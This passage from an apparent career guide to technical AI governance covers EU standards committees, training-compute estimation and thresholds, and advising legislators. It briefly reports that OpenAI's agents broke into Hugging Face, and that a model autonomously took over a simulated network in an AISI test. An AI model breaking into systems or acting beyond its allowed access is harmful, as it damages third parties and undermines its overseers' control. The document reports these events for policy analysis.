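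| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The Commission says this offsets most of the organisations' costs, but acknowledges that they still struggle with slow processes, the cost of taking part and a lack of standards skills. ECOS appears only to monitor the AI work.

There is no good count of how many more experts are needed. The delays are weak evidence of a shortage, because disagreement and more than a thousand comments would slow even a fully staffed committee. The Commission's account of the organisations it funds is better evidence, and suggests that the shortage is worst among groups that can't pay for the work from a product budget.

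### Does industry dominate the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, put written questions about AI standard-setting to the European Commission, which answered them in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). The group later complained that the process remained "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". In reply, the Commission cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

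The survey doesn't settle the question. A self-employed consultant whose clients are AI companies might count as an "independent". Also, only 146 of the 195 eligible people replied. If 74 of them were from outside industry and everyone who didn't reply worked for a company, the true share outside industry would be 38%. The number of people is also a poor measure of their influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting while a charity's volunteer attends a few.

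The Commission defends industry's role because drafting needs people who know how the products work and because companies are the main users of the standards. ETUC also accepts that standard-setting is "primarily for business and by business", but wants others to be able to take part when a subject affects them. Some of these other groups already have influence. SBS leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. National bodies can also reject what a working group has written, as they did in the failed vote on EN 18286.

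The criticism about secrecy is harder for the Commission to answer. Corporate Europe Observatory wants it to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, as it would for its own expert groups. The Commission replies that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a good reason to let people with interests take part, but they could still be required to declare those interests. The Commission also said that it held no documents showing experts' affiliations, and that CEN's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Without knowing the affiliations, the Commission can't easily check whether a committee is balanced.

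The Commission points to other safeguards. It reviews each standard before citing it, and EU countries and the European Parliament can object afterwards. But the Commission also says it cannot interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements. A standard could therefore pass the review with either a 5% or a 10% limit, even though the committee's choice would affect thousands of job applicants.

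The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the case. She wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice had settled the public's right to see finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether people could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request seems reasonable, since publishing affiliations would take little effort and wouldn't keep any engineer off the committee.

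### Standards work as a career

Few people write AI standards full-time. Most contributors also have a job in engineering, testing, law or consultancy, so someone interested in this work should usually look for an employer that will give them time for it.

| Paid route | Typical work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| National and European standards bodies | Running committees, checking procedure and editing texts | Staff don't decide the technical content |
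| AI companies and consultancies | Taking part in committees and applying standards to products | The employer's interests influence the work |
| Testing and certification companies | Checking whether clients meet a standard | Much of the AI market depends on unfinished standards |
| Government agencies | Writing guidance at NIST, or reviewing drafts at the Commission | Commission officials can advise JTC 21 but not draft or vote |
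| Non-profits such as ANEC and SBS | Representing consumers or small companies | Small budgets spread over many subjects |
| Grants such as those from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project | Specific standards tasks by individual experts | Temporary funding |

People working in government can influence standards even without a vote. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can hire outside consultants to assess standards but chose to use its own staff for the AI Act. Grants can also support people in central roles. For example, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists Christian Grafenauer, one of StandICT.eu's fellows, as a convenor on EN 18286.

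The work suits people who can spot ambiguity in a sentence and propose clearer wording that competing companies will accept. Statisticians and machine learning engineers can design the tests. Safety engineers from fields such as medical devices already know how companies prove compliance and where they look for loopholes. Someone who mainly wants to do new research will probably find the work frustrating, because a committee needs methods that many companies can already use.

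Progress is also slow. An expert who joined JTC 21 when it started in June 2021 waited more than five years for the first of its AI Act standards to take legal effect. But a finished standard can last for years and applies in every member country, so one well-chosen metric may affect more products than a single company's test. Harmonised standards have less influence where companies can meet the Act without them, as many small companies can, and the Norwegian adviser warns that they may be the wrong starting point for those companies.

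Newcomers can still contribute. The drafts on bias and datasets had not reached public enquiry in the latest published schedule, and standards bodies normally review their standards at least every five years. A well-argued comment during an enquiry takes only time, and it shows a national body what the commenter could do as a member.

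## Measuring trends in AI

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. To apply it, officials need to know which models exceed it now and how many will in a few years. Trends researchers answer questions like these by collecting data on AI development and turning it into estimates, charts and forecasts. The best-known group is Epoch AI, which also produced the most recent broad estimate of chip smuggling to China.

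### What trends researchers measure

| Quantity | Usual method | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations, or multiply chips, time and speed | Developers keep the inputs secret |
| Chip stocks | Divide chipmakers' revenue by typical prices | Prices differ between customers |
| Data-centre capacity | Study satellite images and building permits | A finished building may be half empty |
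| Spending on training | Price the chip time at cloud rental rates, or add up hardware, energy and staff | Companies that own their chips pay less than the rental price |
| Capabilities | Give successive models the same tests | The tests become too easy |

Researchers often convert one quantity into another, such as a data centre's power use into the number of chips it could run. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, an H100 chip draws 700 watts. The rest of the server multiplies this by about 1.82, and cooling and other losses by about 1.08, which makes nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A site that draws 100 MW could therefore run about 73,000 H100s. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has kept a database of the largest data centres, with their power use, computing power and construction schedules.

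Researchers plot each model's training compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly growth rate, which depends heavily on which models they include. Epoch estimates that the Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models now use, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 45,000 times as much. A line through these two famous models would give a growth rate of 36-fold a year.

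Epoch AI compares models that were at the frontier when they came out. One of its analyses used 63 such models from 2018 onwards and excluded those that developers had adapted from existing ones. Epoch estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses this figure in its scenarios of how AI might develop.

### Counting the operations

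When a language model processes a token, the chips use each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In training, the chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 FLOP more. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

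The rule works only if the model uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design and use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the 37 billion and gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. An analyst who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that V3 was far above the threshold.

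Counting conventions also cause errors. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers (programs that count a model's operations) treat a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Copying such a count gives half the correct figure.

### Multiplying chips, time and speed

If researchers know more about the hardware than about the model, they can use a different formula:

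training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is always below 100%, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

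Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% utilisation, according to Epoch AI. If utilisation were the only uncertain input, the run would have used between 4.7 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP only if utilisation was above 64%. The highest rate for training at scale in Epoch's older guide is a reported 62%.

Researchers can check a count of operations against an estimate from chip time. DeepSeek also reported using about 2.8 million H800 hours for V3. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at full speed these chips would have performed about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The count of operations is a third of that, which implies a plausible utilisation rate. But both calculations use DeepSeek's own figures, so they show only that its account is consistent.

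Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. If a developer discloses too little for either method, researchers can infer compute from test scores. They fit a curve to the scores and compute of models with published figures, then find the amount of compute that matches the new model's scores. This method overestimates compute for developers with unusually good training methods. Epoch leaves these estimates out of its studies of how compute affects test scores, since including them would be circular.

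### Error bars

Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database an uncertainty label, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table applies the three ranges to the invented run. The last two columns assume errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Label | Typical reason | 90% range for the run (FLOP) | Chance it exceeds 10²⁵ | Chance it exceeds 10²⁶ |
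|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (±3×) | Only utilisation is missing | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ | More than 99% | 24% |
| Likely (±10×) | The number format is also unclear | 6 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁶ | 90% | 37% |
| Speculative (±31×) | Researchers had to guess the hardware and training time | 2 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 81% | 41% |

With a "confident" estimate, the best label, a researcher could tell the AI Office that the model had almost certainly passed the EU threshold, but couldn't give a US state a clear answer about a threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch rates its estimate for GPT-4, one of the most important models of recent years, as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

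This problem predates the thresholds. In 2021, Lennart Heim complained in *Transformative AI and Compute* that developers rarely published their training compute or spending, so researchers had to build their own datasets. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* announced an opinion article that asked machine learning researchers to disclose their training compute routinely. Unlike outside researchers, the AI Office can demand a developer's records, but outside estimates can help it decide whom to ask.

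### From an estimate to a legal duty

The hypothetical training run is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its developer would have to meet the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, but the two state laws would not cover the model. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, also used a threshold of 10²⁶.

An analyst also has to know which computation counts toward a legal threshold. The AI Act's recitals include pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, which adapts a model after pre-training. Under SB 53, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Epoch's database lists fine-tuning in a separate column, so someone who copies only the main figure may get a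 lower total than the legal one. If the developer in the example used another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10²⁶ and the state laws would apply.

Developers need to estimate training compute before training ends because the AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The hypothetical run would reach it after about 15 days, and its engineers could predict this from the training plan. So at many companies, someone has to do this calculation before each large run.

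### Why thresholds go out of date

If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it increases tenfold in about 18 months, so a threshold that only the largest model passes today will soon cover many ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable models that developers announce. The EU's threshold is lower, so it covers more models. The AI Office's safety unit, which had 38 staff in July 2026, might follow 30 models closely but not 200.

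Better training methods let capable models fall below a legal threshold for training compute. After a tenfold improvement, a model as capable as one that used 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 10²⁴ and escape the rule. Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. They would have to keep raising it as training compute grows to cover only the leading developers, but keep lowering it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. A single number can't do both for long, and a trends researcher can estimate how quickly it will fail at each.

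Developers also use compute differently now. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training and applied it to a smaller model. A newer and more capable model can therefore be further below a compute threshold than its predecessor. The Epoch AI researchers expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in training compute, so GPT-5 may have been an exception.

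Compute used after training doesn't count toward these thresholds. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to process 100 million tokens, the budget AISI allowed for each attempt at its hacking range. That is 1/500,000 of the EU threshold. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that budget, so an attacker could get much more out of a model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

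The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, had predicted that such changes would make compute thresholds irrelevant to enforcement. In its *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), it called the prediction partially accurate. The US had revoked its order, but for political reasons, and the EU had kept its threshold.

### Is compute a poor proxy for risk?

Critics object that training compute measures how much work went into a model, but officials care about what the model can do. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it came out, though it was trained with a third of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties. A small model trained on biological data might also help someone design a pathogen.

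Defenders of thresholds, including Heim, accept that compute is a crude proxy but argue that it works as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely. Officials can learn a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model, and calculating it takes very little work compared with an evaluation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

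The objection about specialised models is harder to assess. In written testimony to a House committee on competition with China, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, argued that frontier models trained on general data routinely beat smaller, more specialised ones. If this is true in biology, a compute filter would catch the most dangerous models. But his argument was about chips, and he said "routinely", which allows for the exceptions that worry biosecurity experts. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, gave Epoch $80,000 in 2024 and $85,000 in 2025 to track biological AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Tracking them separately is a sensible and inexpensive precaution.

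The defenders' argument is convincing as long as regulators use the threshold to decide what to examine first and somebody keeps it up to date. It doesn't justify treating a model below the threshold as safe. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

Thresholds also work best while they cover few companies. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. Regulators can supervise that few actors, but Epoch's projections show that the group is unlikely to stay small.

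### How the numbers reach policymakers

Trend data reaches officials in several ways. The clearest evidence of demand from a regulator is that the EU AI Office paid Epoch for technical consultations in 2026, though Epoch's client list doesn't describe the advice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 Policy Highlights*, a briefing for policymakers, used Epoch's data for its chart of training compute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was already using *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a study by Epoch's founders, by the time they launched Epoch.

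Researchers can also influence a debate through someone else's testimony. Alperovitch cited a commentary Heim had written for RAND when he told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power of its international competitors to get the same results. He used the commentary to argue that access to chips limits Chinese developers. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim says he checks whether a trend is linear or exponential and takes an exponential one as the signal to alert policymakers.

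These cases show that officials and their advisers use the numbers, but not that a number changed any decision. An adviser may look for a statistic to support a conclusion they have already reached. Officials can also drop the caveats, so a careful researcher puts the range in the same sentence as the estimate.

### Working at Epoch AI

Epoch is the field's main training ground. Seven people founded it in 2022, with backgrounds that included statistics, economics, physics and computer engineering, according to *Announcing Epoch*. It offered its first recruits $60,000 to $80,000 a year, and by 2026 its *Researcher* advertisement listed $100,000 to $250,000. Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had raised more than $10 million in the previous year and published over 100 pieces of work.

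Epoch AI remains small. Its *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed 22 staff in March 2026. Besides the director, there were eight researchers, including the head of data and trends, and two research engineers. The rest worked on software, design, communications or operations. Epoch AI has only a few vacancies a year, so most people who want to do this work will have to find it elsewhere.

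Recent advertisements show how far the work now extends beyond training compute:

- Epoch AI's *Researcher / Senior Researcher* covers data centres, supply chains, opinion polls, benchmarks and AI companies' earnings. Researchers maintain datasets and write short articles as well as long reports.
- Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations* is for someone to test models on realistic office tasks and design the scoring.
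- Epoch AI's *(Senior) Researcher* (2026) includes managing consulting projects for outside clients.
- *Epoch AI is hiring an Economics of AI Researcher*, an older advertisement, expected two to four leading reports a year.

Epoch AI's staff all work remotely, and it invites applications regardless of background or credentials. The listed skills include Python and SQL, a language for querying databases. A candidate without a research record can show ability by choosing a model whose developer disclosed little about it, estimating its compute by two methods, and publishing the calculation with a range and every assumption.

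### Where trends researchers go next

Only three of Epoch's seven founders were still on its staff list in March 2026. Heim's career is the best documented. He trained in electrical engineering and, with a mentor from CSET, spent about 300 hours on *Transformative AI and Compute* to find out whether the field suited him. He also practised forecasting on CSET's public platform. After co-founding Epoch, he led compute governance work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, as Lawfare's *Lennart Heim* describes. From January 2024 to December 2025 he worked at RAND, where he also taught a class on AI governance.

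Heim's route worked because he could apply the same skill to successive policy questions. He began by estimating compute, then studied how governments could control it. Direct moves from trends research into government are harder to find, but the European Commission included quantitative foresight among the specialisms in its July 2026 call for AI Office staff.

Another founder, Marius Hobbhahn, later founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Tamay Besiroglu's departure was more controversial. He had supervised Epoch's research on the economics of AI, and in April 2025 he left with his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to found Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI developers, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Critics complained that donors who wanted AI development to go safely had paid for expertise that Mechanize's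 founders would now use to speed it up. The founders argued that automation would make people much richer.

The worry goes back to Epoch's launch, when a reader commenting on *Announcing Epoch* asked whether publishing analyses of scaling might encourage companies to scale up further. A member of the team replied that companies already had huge incentives to do so, and that Epoch had dropped projects or removed information at least three times because of such concerns. That is a reasonable answer about published data, which anyone can use, including regulators. It doesn't address what staff do after they leave, which no employer can control.

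Funding can create conflicts of interest. Epoch's clients include the investment firm Bridgewater and Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models Epoch tracks. In early 2025, critics objected that Epoch had been slow to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult math problems for testing models, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It now lists its paid work, though it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. A similar list would be useful to someone who plans to move from trends research to a regulator, because the AI Office has conflict-of-interest rules for the people it hires.

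## Advising legislators and ministers

Researchers who study AI trends can publish an estimate when it is ready, but a politician's adviser has to answer before the vote, hearing or interview that prompted the question. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has a science team that answers such questions. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team reviewed 17 draft bills in 2023 and 2024. It once advised a committee's staff on several AI bills for six months, sometimes with only 24 hours to respond.

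When a politician asks a question, the adviser first finds out which decision the answer will inform, because the question is often broader than the decision. They then look for published tests or data and phone a specialist to check their reading. In the reply, the adviser states what is known and how sure they are, and sets out the options. If the politician chooses one, the adviser may draft the text, which legislative lawyers then put into proper form.

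Advisers often present options without recommending one. In *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Congressional Research Service's history of Congress's former science advice office, Carnegie Mellon professor Jon Peha explains that many members would rather get a trustworthy account of the pros and cons and decide for themselves than be told what to do.

### From a test result to a one-page note

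Suppose a committee will vote tomorrow on a bill that would make developers notify the Commerce Department before they release "a model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help". A member asks whether this covers today's models. The bill and the note below are invented, but the test result is one that AISI obtained for the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Part of the note | Text |
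|---|---|
| Answer | Probably yes, but the wording is too vague to enforce. In a British government test, one model took over a simulated company network without human help in 6 of 10 attempts. |
| Limits of the test | The network was small and nobody was defending it. The test doesn't show that the model could break into a bank. |
| Confidence | High that the model can take over a network like this one. Low on how often: the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. |
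| Option 1 | Keep the wording and let the department choose the test. This is quick, but the department could choose a weak one. |
| Option 2 | Write the test into the bill. Companies would know what to expect, but the test could be too easy within a year. |
| Option 3 | Set the number of attempts and the pass mark in the bill, and have the department update the test every year. This needs staff and money. |
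| Draft text for option 3 | "A developer shall notify the Secretary if the model completes the designated test at least once in ten attempts." |

The number of successes and attempts written into a bill affects which models trigger notification. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of completing the test at least once in ten attempts. If the bill required five successes in ten attempts, the same model would have an 85% chance of not triggering notification. If the bill left the number of attempts to the developer, a company could try twice and have a 49% chance of seeing no success. Requiring only one success in ten attempts would also catch about half of the models that succeed only 7% of the time, so the member has to decide whether this stricter rule is worth the extra notifications.

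An official may go on television and repeat one sentence from the note, so the adviser should check how each sentence sounds on its own. The last example in the table below concerns chips, which raise the same problem.

| Misleading sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "AI has a 60% chance of hacking any company" | The figure comes from ten attempts on one undefended network |
| "The model has become twice as good" | The earlier version succeeded 3 times in 10, and chance alone could explain the gap |
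| "Other models can't do this" | A model that fails ten times could still have a success rate of up to 31% |
| "Anyone with a chatbot can do this" | AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a public version may refuse |
| "The H200 is no more powerful than the H100" | The two chips calculate equally fast, but the H200 has more memory, which helps it run finished models |

### Who advises Congress

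Each member of Congress has a personal staff, and each committee has its own. Committee staff usually supply the technical knowledge. They prepare briefings, which personal staff adapt to their member's priorities. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, October 2026) reported that no one on any House member's personal staff appeared to work only on AI. Most of the staff who cover AI also cover other subjects.

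Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to hire an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security, who will work alongside the staffer responsible for legislation. He doesn't sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills, so he can't rely on their experts. Irwin expects other members to hire fellows too.

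Committee jobs depend on elections because the majority party hires most of the staff. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Democratic committee leaders will choose most of the technical staff from January. A special committee on AI would create more posts, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

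Senate staff also have trouble trying out the technology they advise on. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported in September that staff could use three AI chat services but no agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own. The committee that oversees these rules says they protect the Senate's data. That concern is reasonable after agents broke into Hugging Face, but advisers could try agents on a separate computer that holds no Senate data.

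### The Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for technical advice. The office produced about 750 reports and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. For most of the office's last decade, Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, and the office relied heavily on outside contractors. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

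Critics accused the office of duplicating other agencies, working too slowly and favouring Democrats. The complaint about speed was the strongest. Participants in a 2018 workshop recalled that reports could take 18 months or more, and a Congress lasts only 24. A member who requested an 18-month report seven months into a Congress would get it after the next election. Supporters replied that the office also gave briefings and testimony while it worked on its long studies.

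The charge of bias centred on a study of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said that the office had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls the office a "resounding success" and blames its closure on conservative hostility. His account leaves out complaints from the other party. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, reported colleagues' doubts about the office as early as 1979.

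Congress later gave much of the office's role to GAO, whose science team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. GAO's two-page Science & Tech Spotlights usually take three months to produce. One on deepfakes explains that detection tools have limited effect in real use, that watermarks may help but are hard to apply, and that identifying a fake doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. A legislator can use all three points without knowing how a detector works. The team also gave more than 90 quick consultations in 2024, which reached more than a dozen committees but the offices of only a little over 20 of the 535 members.

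It is less clear whether GAO has fully replaced the old office. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found four gaps in Congress's science advice and recommended both expanding existing agencies and creating a new advisory office. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman, pointed out in written testimony that Congress had only expanded existing agencies (Takano (2024)). GAO says it has since substantially closed the gaps, but it is judging its own work. Its growth may also be over, since its 2027 budget request would leave GAO as a whole with 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 financial year.

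In late October 2026, Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the main complaint about its predecessor. Scientists and engineers could join it for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies (Will, 2026: *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). The bill provides no funding, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Similar bills have failed before. The most recent funding request was $6 million, about 0.7% of what GAO has requested for 2027.

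### Placement fellowships

Many technical people start working in Congress through a fellowship, in which an outside organisation pays them to work for a member or committee. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started the oldest of the main programmes in 1973 with seven fellows in Congress. Applicants generally need a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering and several years of experience. Scientific societies fund many of the fellows.

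TechCongress, founded by a former congressional staffer, recruits people from the technology industry as well as from universities, usually fewer than 20 at a time. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who work on AI and biotechnology in government offices and think tanks, and had more than a dozen AI fellows in 2023. These placements involve daily work for officials, unlike research fellowships, which mostly involve writing papers.

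Some alumni have had long careers in policy. Holt was a congressional fellow in the early 1980s and later spent 16 years in the House, where he tried to revive the OTA. Christopher Soghoian, a computer security researcher, went from TechCongress to a permanent post advising Senator Ron Wyden on privacy and cybersecurity. Famous alumni are a poor guide to typical outcomes, so candidates should ask each programme how many people applied for the last class, how many found a placement and where they work now.

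### Ministers' advisers

A minister's adviser has fewer people to persuade than an adviser in a legislature, but depends more on one person's trust. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, could take AISI's test results straight to the British prime minister while she was his AI adviser. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from her full-time roles for personal reasons. She is now AISI's vice-chair, security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

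The Taskforce is a larger source of advice. Lord Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, chairs it (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, runs it from the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). A technical specialist who wants to advise ministers is more likely to find a job on a team like this than as the prime minister's only AI adviser.

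The most senior posts often go to people the leader already trusts. Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose in October to lead the Super Intelligence Force, has an engineering degree but spent most of his career in law, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. Canada's new 13-member AI council includes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, but also Prime Minister Mark Carney's former principal secretary, according to Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council*. Most of the paid work will be in the small team of officials that supports the council.

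### Expert panels and parliamentary offices

The EU AI Act's scientific panel gives independent experts a formal role that ministers' advisers lack. Its members can warn the AI Office about systemic risks, advise on which models to classify as posing them, and help develop testing methods. National authorities can also consult them. Members must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of interests. Panel work is part-time, so it suits established researchers who want to keep their jobs. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, by contrast, is a staff member.

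Many parliaments have a permanent office for science advice. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings for members of both houses and takes doctoral students for placements of about three months. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the German parliament's technology assessment office. Such offices share their work through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, whose project database also lists reports by the US Government Accountability Office. Jobs in these offices suit people who like explaining a new subject every few months, and are more secure than a job with a single politician.

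### How much technical knowledge an adviser needs

A doctorate is often unnecessary. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* cites experts in Washington who say policy employers can be keen to hire people with a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning. This evidence is second-hand, dates from 2024 and comes from an organisation that encourages such careers, but it fits the daily work. An adviser who wrote the note above would need to understand sampling error and what a token budget is, but wouldn't have to build a cyber range.

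Other posts require more training. At least 42 members of GAO's science team have doctorates, and GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics* lists data scientists, systems engineers and operations research analysts among its staff. They write long assessments that other specialists will check. In a congressional office, being able to write clearly in an hour, admit uncertainty and find the right specialist to call matters more than a second degree.

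### Outside money, short stays and ignored advice

The most serious criticism of fellowships is about who pays for them. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding Horizon's fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward speculative long-term risks and away from rules that would affect AI companies sooner. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for six AI fellows that AAAS placed in the Senate.

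Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and didn't select fellows for their views on AI risk. Offices also choose their own fellows and can ignore what they say. These are good answers to the charge that funders dictate advice, but a funder can also influence Congress by deciding which subjects get fellows, and people who share its concerns are more likely to apply. Offices should publish who pays each fellow, and Congress could avoid the problem by paying for more of its own experts. Other sources of advice aren't necessarily neutral either. Max Moran cites a count showing that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 in total.

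The short length of fellowships is a weaker objection. When a fellow leaves after a year, the office loses their knowledge of a bill that may need several years to pass, and the proposed Congressional Office of Technology would have the same problem if it relied on scientists on leave. But people who have recently worked on AI know things that a permanent official may have missed, and some fellows stay on as staff. An office with a permanent core and temporary specialists would have both continuity and recent technical knowledge.

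Politicians can also ignore good advice, as the White House largely did with CAISSI's. GAO's science team has one of the few counts of how often advice leads to action. The team made 210 recommendations to federal agencies in audits published between 2019 and early 2025. Agencies agreed with 194 of them but had carried out only 94, or 45% of the total, though some were recent. Legislators are under even less pressure to act, since no auditor checks whether they followed a briefing.

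Advice can still be useful later. In June 2026, Representative Moran introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Congress hasn't passed the bill, but when members wanted a response to the attack, they had a draft to work from.

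## Research institutes and companies that hire technical governance staff

Advisers who need technical help often phone specialists, many of whom work for think tanks, non-profits and AI companies. Think tanks and non-profits also publish much of the research on chip tracking and verification. They usually hire a few people at a time, for jobs that combine technical analysis with a lot of writing.

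### What three employers ask for

RAND has by far the largest of the three teams in the table below. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology has more than 75 staff, though some work on biotechnology. Among other subjects, the center studies how governments could verify international agreements on AI.

In September 2026, IAPS advertised for up to two researchers (*Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*) to join a team that studies autonomous hacking by AI systems, AI in defence, and how to prepare for incidents. In June 2026, a job site reposted MIRI's opening for a *Technical Governance Researcher* on a team that studies how governments could halt the development of the most dangerous AI.

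| | RAND | IAPS | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Policy briefs, memos and reports, plus test software in security posts | Long research projects and quick answers to requests | Papers, replies to government consultations, briefings and some model evaluations |
| Technical skill | For security posts, familiarity with AI hardware and software | Fluency in AI safety and frontier systems, or proof of learning such subjects quickly | Strong background in AI safety |
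| Degree | PhD, master's plus three years' experience, or bachelor's plus five | None listed | No formal requirement |
| Policy experience | Useful for security posts | No national security background needed | One of three preferred backgrounds |
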